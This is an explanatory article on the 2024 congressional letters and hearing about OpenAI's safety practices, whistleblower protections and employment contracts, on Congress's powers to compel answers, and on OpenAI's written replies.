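# Congressional inquiries into OpenAI in 2024 after safety departures and whistleblower complaints

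## What prompted the inquiries, and what Congress could compel

In the summer of 2024, members of the US Congress questioned OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, about its safety work and its treatment of employees who criticised it. Five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote on 1 August, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both of Massachusetts, wrote on 8 August. On 17 September, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee took sworn testimony from former insiders of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

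The first of these letters came after ten weeks of bad news about the company, most of which the senators took from the press. The footnotes of the Schatz letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) are mostly links to the New York Times, the Washington Post, Vox and Fortune.

### The May resignations

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The team would look for ways to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". OpenAI set it a four-year deadline and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), led the team.

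The team lasted ten months. As a board member, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he quickly recanted and stayed away from the company after Altman returned. OpenAI announced Sutskever's resignation on 14 May 2024, the day after it launched its GPT-4o model. Leike quit the same night with a post that read "I resigned", as Business Insider reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec calls out Sam Altman for choosing 'shiny products'* (2024).

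Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a "breaking point" (quoted in the Milwaukee Independent), and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (quoted in Lawfare). His most widely quoted line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which is echoed in the title of *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

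Wired had reported that the team no longer existed before Leike posted, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. The Washington Post later wrote that OpenAI had redistributed the team to other parts of the company, a gentler description that may be fair for the individual researchers. But OpenAI had publicly promised computing power to a team that no longer existed, and on 21 May Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from unnamed sources that the company had never kept that promise.

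Leike's posts show that a senior manager with direct knowledge thought his team had too few resources and that products came first. They are good evidence of a dispute over priorities, but they give only one side of it. The Lawfare article went further than this evidence supports, concluding from the resignations that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously and treating the posts as nearly an admission of this.

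At the end of the month, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, and said the same day that it had begun training its next frontier model, as VentureBeat noted.

### The open letter of 4 June

A week later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which shifted the argument from one company's priorities to the law. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

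The signatories' case rested on a gap in whistleblower law. Ordinary protections, they wrote, focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the dangers that worried them broke no law because nobody had yet regulated them. Meanwhile broad confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise such worries only with the companies that might be at fault. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by taking away a financial stake that the employee has already earned.
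2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to bring concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may speak to the public about risks as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had resigned from OpenAI in April after "losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also signed. He said he had nothing in particular to warn about, but wanted every frontier company to guarantee the right to warn before anyone needed it.

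Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, raised a serious objection to the fourth principle in a reply that the blogger Zvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam accepted the need for some whistleblower protection but thought that leaks of confidential material from AI laboratories could be "outright dangerous". He read the letter as a demand that safety staff be free to disclose whatever they judged fit. He also worried about the unwritten bargain that had always let laboratory staff talk openly about AI risk as long as they kept the company's secrets. Zvi mostly sided with the signatories but agreed that the fourth principle was "asking a lot".

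Achiam's reading is too strong for a company that builds the anonymous channel, because the signatories accepted that employees should use such a channel first. But they kept the freedom to go to the public where no channel exists, and they thought the channels did not exist yet. Achiam's objection was therefore strongest during the months when Congress was paying attention. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, answered that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but her statement did not address any of the four principles.

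### The hack and the one-week test

On 4 July the New York Times reported that OpenAI had been hacked in 2023. The senators cited the article when they asked how the company would stop foreign adversaries from stealing a model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team, had already said in a podcast interview, which Zvi summarised, that he wrote a memo about weak defences against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said that human resources then gave him a formal warning, and that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. Zvi had seen no denial of Aschenbrenner's account, but stressed that it was one man's version.

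The report that did most to prompt the Schatz letter came eight days later, on 12 July, when the Washington Post described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, in an article the Sun Journal carried in full. OpenAI had a procedure for measuring catastrophic risks, defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was its first big chance to use it. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that the company could meet the May launch date its leaders had set. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

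OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", while conceding that the launch had been stressful for staff, and added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to allow more safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, gave the fuller defence:

- The team had rehearsed for weeks, and had human evaluators ready in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
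- In April it had agreed a fallback with the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the results were alarming, the company would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
- One week was enough to complete the work, though the timing was "squeezed" and the company was now "rethinking our whole way of doing it".

Both sides say the evaluations took one week, and the employees who complained had themselves expected the model to pass. Nobody in the article alleged that GPT-4o failed a test or that OpenAI hid a result. They still disagree about whether a test can be effective when the launch date is set first. The fallback plan is a reasonable answer to that concern if OpenAI would really have used it, but no outsider could find out whether it would have. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post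 more generally that "we have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

The next day the Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment agreements. The Schatz letter went out nine days later. *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) traced the letter to these two articles.

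### A promise to the White House

The hurried test mattered to senators partly because OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 on independent safety testing, public transparency and safeguards for increasingly capable models. More than a dozen companies eventually did the same, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. The White House said the commitments would stay in effect until similar regulation came into force.

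OpenAI's commitments to the Biden administration were promises with no statute behind them. A federal agency gets its power to inspect a company, order it to do something or fine it from laws passed by Congress. A company's pledge cannot create that power, so an agency that thought OpenAI had tested GPT-4o badly would have needed some other legal authority to act. When the Post asked about the GPT-4o tests, the White House spokeswoman said that President Biden "expects" companies to meet their commitments. The executive branch could do little more than that on the basis of the pledge alone. Biden himself had said that new laws would have to come from Congress.

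In practice, this left OpenAI to judge its own compliance. Held told the Post that the company had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the commitments. The senators ended their letter by requesting documents on how OpenAI planned to keep its promise. OpenAI had made the promise voluntarily and had no legal duty to provide the documents.

### Letters, subpoenas and contempt

Congress has ways to compel a private company to talk. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and their aides from the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, describes them. Most of the guide concerns oversight of government agencies, but the same tools generally work on businesses.

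Any senator or representative may investigate on their own initiative, but without the backing of a committee or the whole chamber they generally cannot issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. OpenAI could therefore have ignored a letter from five senators without breaking the law. Companies usually answer such letters anyway, and most day-to-day congressional investigation relies on voluntary requests. OpenAI also had its own reasons to respond, since it was working with national security agencies and Congress was considering how to regulate it. But in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court observed that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete", and for that reason held that Congress needs some means of compulsion.

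The rules of both chambers allow every standing committee and subcommittee to subpoena witnesses and documents. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, fall within the committee's subject area and follow the committee's own rules. Courts have thrown out contempt convictions when committees did not meet these requirements. In one case, a bookseller's officer defied a House committee on lobbying. The Supreme Court sided with him in 1953 because the committee's authority covered direct approaches to Congress, and he had tried only to influence public opinion.

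OpenAI would have had few grounds for refusing a valid subpoena. A corporation cannot plead the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. Courts have also held that private parties may not withhold documents from Congress merely because a law restricts their release to the public. A company that objects generally cannot sue to block the subpoena in advance, so it has to refuse and then argue its case when Congress tries to enforce it.

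Enforcement can take three forms:

- **Criminal contempt.** Wilful refusal is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. In practice the committee reports the refusal to its chamber, the chamber votes, and the matter goes to a federal prosecutor. The Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to proceed, and a conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the documents.
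- **A civil lawsuit.** The Senate can ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance. A witness who then still refuses is in contempt of court, so this route is more likely to yield the information.
- **Inherent contempt.** Either chamber may arrest and hold a witness on its own authority. Neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

A civil suit is the realistic option against a business. A federal statute gives the Senate a clear right to sue, and its only exception, for executive branch officials who assert a governmental privilege, does not cover companies. The Senate still uses this option, and approved a civil action against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company, during the same Congress that questioned OpenAI.

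A subpoena can also give legal cover to a witness who wants to cooperate but worries about a duty of secrecy. The Congressional Research Service describes this "friendly subpoena" as an option for people who cite a nondisclosure statute, but it would seem just as useful to a former employee under a confidentiality agreement.

### When a false answer is a crime

Congress can compel answers, but it relies mainly on two federal statutes to deter false ones. The perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, requires an oath. The general false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, does not, but it applies to statements made to Congress only in certain settings.

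| | Perjury (section 1621) | False statements (section 1001) |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Setting in Congress | A competent body, with a quorum present when the witness speaks | An administrative matter, or an investigation or review under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress |
| State of mind | Wilful | Knowing and wilful |
| Importance | The false statement must be material | The false statement must be material |
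| Usual maximum prison term | Five years | Five years |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the body that receives it, and prosecutors need not show that it fooled anyone. Section 1001 applies to corporations as well as people, and courts have convicted corporations under it. Prosecutors who charge concealment rather than an outright falsehood must also show that the accused had a legal duty to disclose, so a company that answers a letter voluntarily can leave out a great deal.

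A perjury conviction traditionally requires two witnesses, and courts apply the quorum rule strictly. One senator is a quorum for most Senate committees, but an appeals court once reversed a perjury conviction because the committee had never published its one-member quorum rule.

So a lie told under oath at a hearing may fall under both statutes, and a lie in a document for a committee's investigation falls under section 1001 even if it is unsworn. It is uncertain whether section 1001 covers a lie in a written reply to members who are not acting on behalf of a committee, the situation that mattered most in the summer of 2024.

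The doubt comes from the law's history. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that section 1001 did not cover statements made to courts, and most lower courts took the ruling to exclude statements to Congress too. The *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* restored only part of that coverage. Witnesses had warned that a blanket rule would discourage people from giving Congress information, and lawmakers wanted to protect the free flow of submissions from constituents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*. An earlier version of the bill, in a House report published that July, would have covered investigative matters only where a person supplied information to "a duly authorized investigation". The final text added "review" and listed the bodies whose authority counts.

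Representative Bill McCollum, who had proposed the limit on the law's reach in Congress, explained on the House floor what counts as a review. *Lying to Congress* (Wallace, 1998) quotes him as saying that the chairman of a committee or similar body ordinarily starts a review, and that the phrase "investigation or review" does not include "routine fact gathering or miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff". On that reading, a reply to the Schatz letter falls outside the statute because the senators named no committee and invoked no committee's authority. The provision for administrative matters does not cover the reply either, since it applies to documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit, and no law required OpenAI to write back.

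Section 1001 probably did not reach a reply to the five senators, though OpenAI's lawyers could not have been sure of it. A prosecutor could argue that a senator's office is an "office of the Congress", which the statute also mentions. Wallace himself thought that the amended law would apply to "most correspondence" with Congress, and McCollum's remarks do not bind a court because they were one member's explanation of the text. But the drafters chose a different phrase, "any office or officer within the legislative branch", for the administrative provision a few lines earlier, which suggests that they knew how to include individual members when they meant to.

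Who asks a question can matter more than the form of the answer. In *United States v. North* (1988), a case from the Iran–Contra affair, prosecutors charged the White House aide Oliver North over allegedly false statements in letters answering the chairmen of House committees. The case predates the 1996 law, so it is no guide to the present wording, but it shows that correspondence with a committee can lead to charges. The law against obstructing Congress, 18 U.S.C. 1505, has a similar limit. It protects inquiries by a chamber or its committees and does not mention questions from members acting alone.

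### Who held which powers in 2024

None of the letter-writers could force OpenAI to answer. Grassley came closest to having a committee behind him, because he wrote as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, its senior member from the minority party. Under the rules that the Congressional Research Service described in March 2026, the chairs of nearly all Senate committees need the ranking member's consent to issue a subpoena. That lets a ranking member block a chair's subpoena, but it gave Grassley no power to issue his own. Even with the chair's help, he might have faced a challenge over jurisdiction, since employment contracts at an AI company have little to do with the federal budget. He did have the leverage of any senator, who can slow down bills and committee business until colleagues pay attention. Warren and Trahan, who wrote together from different chambers, had no subpoena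 power either.

Of everyone who questioned OpenAI that summer, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was the one who could plausibly have compelled it to hand over internal records. He chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which held the September hearing, and Senate rules give subcommittees the power to subpoena. The same rules on consent suggest that he would have needed the agreement of his ranking member, Josh Hawley of Missouri. That agreement was a realistic possibility, because the two had jointly proposed a framework for regulating AI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) praised the framework for its plan for an independent oversight body.

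Saunders and the other former insiders therefore took on more legal risk than OpenAI, even though the company held the records that would have settled most of the questions. They testified to a subcommittee under oath and could have been prosecuted for deliberately lying about any material point, while OpenAI responded to lawmakers by letter.

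## The lawmakers' questions and OpenAI's written answers

OpenAI replied to the Schatz letter within nine days. No public reply to the Grassley or Warren–Trahan letters is known. In those two letters, the lawmakers asked for contracts, counts of complaints and records of conflicts of interest, which would have been the hardest material to present favourably.

| | Schatz letter | Grassley letter | Warren–Trahan letter |
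|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 July 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Signatories | Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner (Democrats) and Angus King (independent) | Senator Chuck Grassley (Republican) | Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Democrats) |
| Deadline | 13 August | 15 August | 22 August |
| Requests | Twelve | Three | Five, each in several parts |
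| Main sources | Press reports and OpenAI's own announcements | A whistleblowers' letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and press reports | Press reports, the whistleblowers' letter and OpenAI's reply to the five senators |
| Reply | Kwon letter, 31 July | None public | None public |

### What the five senators asked

Nine of the twelve requests in the letter that Senator Schatz's office published begin with a yes-or-no question. Requests 5 and 10 are open-ended questions about security against theft and monitoring after release, respectively. Request 12 is the only one for documents.

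OpenAI could easily have answered yes to every yes-or-no question, and the senators, who were working mainly from newspaper articles, would have had little to check its answers against. But direct questions also make evasions easy to spot, and a critic of OpenAI soon used the senators' list for that purpose.

Request 3 concerned tender offers, which are occasional organised sales of a private company's equity. Staff depend on them to turn their equity into money because they cannot sell it on a stock exchange. A company could promise never to cancel a critic's vested equity and still make it nearly useless by excluding the critic from every sale. The senators asked OpenAI to remove any contract term that would let it punish people in such ways.

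In request 6, the senators asked whether OpenAI followed the rules in its own Supplier Code of Conduct, which requires suppliers to adopt strict policies against retaliation and give whistleblowers a safe channel. They also asked to whom OpenAI's whistleblower channels reported. This matters because a complaint about the chief executive does little good if it goes to people who answer to him.

In Request 10, the most technical, the senators asked what misuse OpenAI had seen from its latest language models, and how widespread a problem would have to be before its monitoring would very probably catch it. A useful answer to the second question would have included a number, because monitoring that reliably catches a kind of misuse only after thousands of people have tried it offers little protection against a handful of people who want help with a biological weapon. OpenAI might have had good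 reason to keep such a figure out of a public letter, since those people could also have used it to judge how much they could do unnoticed.

In Request 9, the lawmakers asked OpenAI to commit to letting US government agencies test its next foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which it would build products, before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made a similar pledge in 2023 to share models with the British government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

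### OpenAI's reply of 31 July

After the Schatz letter went out, OpenAI first posted statements on X about its new Safety and Security Committee, its Preparedness Framework (the company's procedure for measuring catastrophic risks) and its revision of employment contracts. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* describes these statements as a possible response to the senators.

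OpenAI replied formally on 31 July, thirteen days before the deadline, in a letter of at least six pages signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Several news outlets quoted his assurance to the senators that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". He made no specific commitment in that sentence, but other passages were more specific.

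The Washington Post published the Kwon letter, but most readers learned of it through summaries and quotations. Bloomberg described it in an article that NDTV carried as *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. The Post included a detail or two in a story about Grassley, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024). Warren and Trahan quoted it by page number in their own letter (U.S. Senate, 2024). These accounts, together with passages that a critic copied out, describe at least partial answers to eight of the twelve requests. The other four have no reported answer, though Kwon may have answered them in passages that none of these accounts mentions.

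| Request | OpenAI's reported answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour the 20 percent computing pledge, and by what steps? If not, what share goes to safety? | It will uphold the pledge, which covers safety work across the company over several years. No steps or current share reported. | Partly answered |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual. | Answered |
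| 3. Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled vested equity and will not do so. Nothing on tender offers. | Partly answered |
| 4. How can staff raise safety and security concerns, and what happens next? (4a) Have they raised any about cybersecurity? | Staff can use an anonymous hotline, and the employee handbook lists other routes. No answer to 4a. | Partly answered; 4a not answered |
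| 5. How does it protect its models and research from theft? | None reported. | No reported answer |
| 6. Does it follow the whistleblower rules it sets for suppliers, and to whom do its channels report? | The handbook forbids retaliation, and the hotline accepts anonymous reports. Nothing reported on who receives them. | Partly answered |
| 7. Can independent experts test its systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 external experts on the risks of GPT-4o. | Answered |
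| 8. Will independent experts have a part in its testing and its governance? | It cited the external experts and its new Safety and Security Committee. Nothing reported on outsiders in governance. | Partly answered |
| 9. Will it commit its next foundation model to government testing before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" on early access for the US AI Safety Institute. | Partly answered |
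| 10. How does it monitor models after release, what has it found, and how large must a problem be to show up? | None reported. | No reported answer |
| 11. Will it publish retrospective assessments of its models' impact? | None reported. | No reported answer |
| 12. Documents on how it will meet its White House commitments | None reported. | No reported answer |

OpenAI answered request 2 more precisely in its letter to the senators than in its statement to the press. According to NDTV's account, the letter made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. The next day, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Post that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees", without mentioning the exception.

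In response to request 7, OpenAI cited "more than 100 external experts," which does answer whether it lets outsiders test its systems. But the figure doesn't show when those experts saw GPT-4o, how much access they had, or whether anyone could have delayed the launch on their advice. The senators had asked because of the Post's report on the one-week evaluations, which could be accurate even with that many outside testers.

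In request 8, the senators asked whether independent experts would have a place in OpenAI's governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". VentureBeat's *Next OpenAI model will first undergo safety checks by U.S. government* listed the committee's leaders as Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman was helping to lead a review of processes he was responsible for as chief executive, and Engadget noted that the arrangement had raised concerns about self-policing. Kwon could truthfully cite the committee as a sign that OpenAI took oversight seriously, but on its own it did not provide the independence the senators had asked about.

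### Altman's post of 1 August

The day after Kwon signed the letter, Altman posted "a few quick updates about safety at openai" on X. He covered the computing pledge, access for the US AI Safety Institute, and the contract terms that OpenAI had voided in May. Kwon had already addressed all three. *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing* reproduced a fuller text of the post, in which Altman added that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns, and said of the old terms that "we've worked hard to make it right".

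The post got more attention than the letter, mainly for its news about government access, which the press made sound firmer than it was. Altman wrote that OpenAI and the institute were still negotiating the terms on which the institute would get "early access to our next foundation model". VentureBeat's headline said that the next model would first undergo government safety checks, and the article attributed that claim to Altman. Engadget called Altman's statement a vow. In the words these outlets quoted, neither Altman nor Kwon had promised to hold a model back until the government finished testing it.

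### Did OpenAI ignore the important questions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows how AI companies keep their safety promises, read the whole Kwon letter and found it frustrating. He wrote that OpenAI had ignored all the important questions and instead boasted about loosely related safety work. He considered questions 3, 4a and 9 the most important. He thought 6 might belong with them, but said he did not know enough about the facts.

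He is right about request 3. The senators had asked specifically about exclusion from tender offers, and Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so whatever an employee had signed. "Ignored" is slightly unfair, because Kwon's answer does cover one way of punishing a critic. But the senators evidently knew that a company could let employees keep their equity and still stop them from selling it by excluding them from tender offers.

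Stein-Perlman found the omission puzzling because OpenAI had so little to gain from it. He doubted that the company would exclude its critics from a sale, since doing so would look terrible after Altman's public assurances about vested equity, and he noted that OpenAI had said something internally about including former staff. If OpenAI did not plan to exclude anyone, it would have lost nothing by clearly committing to include them. The omission kept former employees a little more nervous than they needed to be. Careless drafting would explain it as well as a deliberate threat would, but a former employee deciding whether to talk to a reporter could not tell which.

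His point about 4a, which asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity, is stronger. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already said publicly, in the interview that Zvi summarised, that he shared a memo on this subject with the board. If his account is true, the accurate answer to 4a was yes. OpenAI may have had legal reasons to avoid anything connected with his dismissal, but a one-word yes would not have identified him or revealed a weakness. It would only have prompted the senators to ask what the company did in response.

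The criticism goes too far on request 9. Kwon plainly replied to it when he told the senators that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute to give it early access to the next model. The better complaint is that he offered less than they had asked for. They wanted a commitment, but he described talks that could still have failed. They also asked for testing and assessment before deployment, and "early access" doesn't specify how early, or what happens if the testers find something alarming. OpenAI signed an agreement at the end of August, so Kwon's description of the talks seems to have been accurate.

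Stein-Perlman also accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of its computing pledge, but later conceded that he was partly wrong. His overall judgement still holds in a weaker form, since OpenAI partly addressed two of his three main questions and did not address the third. His choice of questions is also debatable. Requests 10 and 12 may have mattered more to a legislator than any of his three, because in them the lawmakers asked for evidence on how OpenAI monitored its released models and how it planned to keep its promises to the White House. None of the published accounts describes an answer to either request.

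There is a decent case for OpenAI's response. The company had no legal duty to reply, and it did so in less than half the time the senators allowed. A senior executive signed claims that outsiders could in principle check, including the month a hotline opened and the wording of a handbook. A full answer to request 5 would have told thieves how OpenAI guards its models. The Kwon letter quickly reached the Washington Post, which shows why a company might keep such details out of letters to Congress. It would also have been rash to promise the outcome of an unfinished negotiation with a government institute.

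OpenAI replied quickly, but it still had thirteen days left to gather data on misuse or assemble the documents for request 12. It could also have offered the senators a confidential briefing on security, and perhaps it did. Secrecy does not explain why OpenAI did not address 4a or tender offers, since a sentence on each would have been enough.

### Grassley asks for the contracts

Grassley's letter went out on 1 August, the same day as Altman's post. He had better material than the five senators. Whistleblowers had given his office a copy of their 1 July letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, and the office shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley also cited his earlier letters and statements, going back to 2014, about gag clauses in federal agencies. He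 was now applying the same concern to a private company.

Grassley's staff had been asking OpenAI for records privately. Grassley (2024) wrote that they had spoken with OpenAI's staff on 19 July and again on 29 July. His spokeswoman, Clare Slattery, told the Post that they had asked for documents about past and current employment agreements, which OpenAI had not yet provided. So OpenAI had had at least one request for records for nearly two weeks when Grassley went public. In that time it had written a reply of at least six pages to the five senators. Lawyers may need longer to clear contracts for release than to write a letter, but the contrast is awkward for OpenAI, especially as Kwon was telling the senators that the company had already updated its documents.

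Grassley asked for three things:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities? For each, he wanted the records, including whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosure.
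3. How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, and what were their basis and outcome?

Request 1 was the easiest for OpenAI to meet and also the hardest to evade, because a lawyer can check whether a contract still contains a clause.

Request 2 was a cleverer test of the whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If the allegation was true and staff had obeyed, OpenAI should have had a list of their requests. Any refusals on that list would have been very damaging. A count of zero would have been hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody wanted to report anything, that people had reported without asking, or that the clause had scared them out of reporting.

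Only OpenAI or the SEC could have answered request 3. The SEC does not usually confirm that it is investigating a company, so a voluntary answer from OpenAI was the quickest way for Grassley to find out whether the complaint had prompted an investigation.

OpenAI responded through the press. Bourgeois said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May, and that it had "updated our documents accordingly". If accurate, this answers the yes-or-no part of Grassley's first request, but only for the non-disparagement terms. It does not address the other agreements he listed, and it includes no contract, count of employees' requests or information about the SEC. The Post story quoting Bourgeois, as republished by the Press Herald, also said that the Post had obtained Grassley's letter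 exclusively. Grassley could not issue a subpoena, so publicity was his main means of pressure, and it produced a statement within the day but no documents.

### Warren and Trahan test the reply

A week later, Warren and Trahan also gave their letter to a single outlet, which reported it under the headline *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (The Verge, 2024). In most of their questions, they asked for the record behind a statement in the Kwon letter.

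Kwon had written that OpenAI introduced an "Integrity Line" in March 2024 that let staff anonymously raise concerns about AI safety or breaches of law and policy. Warren and Trahan asked how the company had told employees about it, how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what became of them, and whether anyone who used the line had suffered for it.

OpenAI had already mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" on 4 June, weeks before any of the lawmakers wrote, so the hotline was not a concession to Congress. The mention came in a statement to Axios for *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), responding to that day's open letter, whose signatories wanted an anonymous channel that reached beyond the company. If Kwon's date is right, the hotline was then about three months old. Either the signatories who still worked at OpenAI had not heard of it or they did not think it was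 good enough. The second explanation may well be right, since nothing that OpenAI quoted about the hotline suggests that reports went to anyone outside the company. An answer to Warren and Trahan's question about how OpenAI had publicised the hotline would have helped to show which explanation was correct.

A low number of reports might have meant that staff had few worries or that they did not trust the hotline. The number of reports that reached the board would have been more revealing, because it would have shown whether directors heard about safety problems from anyone other than the executives they were supposed to supervise.

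Kwon had written that the employee handbook prohibits retaliation and makes clear that staff may report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked for the current handbook and every version since January 2022, which would have shown when OpenAI added this language. They also asked which document governs if the handbook conflicts with an employment agreement. The whistleblowers had alleged that the agreements restricted employees' ability to report to the SEC. An employee who had signed such an agreement and then read the handbook would have had to guess which of the two the company would enforce. If the agreement prevailed, the handbook could offer little protection even if Kwon had described it accurately.

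For the same reason, the lawmakers wanted copies of the messages OpenAI sent to staff in May and July about non-disparagement, along with the updated documents. Kwon had described all of these to the senators, but the request suggests he had not attached them.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Kwon had told the senators that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve decisions to release models "above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was and how the board reached its decisions. They wanted a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked for a full account of every time a product had bypassed safety review, and asked whether the planned agreement would give the US AI Safety Institute any power to delay or stop a release.

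Warren and Trahan pointed to a case from 2022, when Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in a version of Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft denied this at first and then admitted it, according to the New York Times report they cited. OpenAI had a safety board at the time, but its partner put the model in front of users without waiting for approval, which shows why the existence of a board was never the main issue.

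Evidence on this point from inside the company emerged only in May 2026, at the trial in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct. In a video deposition played there, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's, Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reported.

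Kwon was also the executive who described the board to the senators in 2024. Murati's testimony does not make his description false, since she was one witness speaking about one model, and a board can review most releases properly even if someone once tried to bypass it. But her account is the kind of information Warren and Trahan wanted when they asked about bypasses, and nobody could have learned it from the sentence Kwon wrote. His letter is good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to put in writing under an executive's name, and lawmakers and journalists can hold the company to it later. Congress would have needed the board's records, or witnesses who had dealt with the board, to find out whether it worked as he described.

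### Altman's investments

Warren and Trahan's last set of questions concerned Altman's personal investments, which the Schatz letter did not ask about. Citing the Wall Street Journal, they wrote that his investments were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of start-ups that did business with OpenAI. They gave Reddit and the chip developer RainAI as examples. Altman controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit, and when OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, the share price rose by 10.5 percent and his stake gained $69 million. He had also invested more than $1 million in RainAI, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from the company.

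The two lawmakers argued that being on both sides of such deals might strengthen Altman's incentive to release products quickly, despite safety concerns. This is the weakest argument in their letter, because a stake in Reddit gives him a reason to favor a content deal with Reddit, but much less clearly a reason to hurry a safety test. The examples do support a simpler worry, that OpenAI needed someone other than Altman to judge whether such deals were good for the company.

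After Altman returned in late 2023, OpenAI reportedly set up an audit committee and adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy. Warren and Trahan asked for the policy and a list of any investigations the committee had carried out into Altman's conflicts. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell a holding or stay out of a decision.

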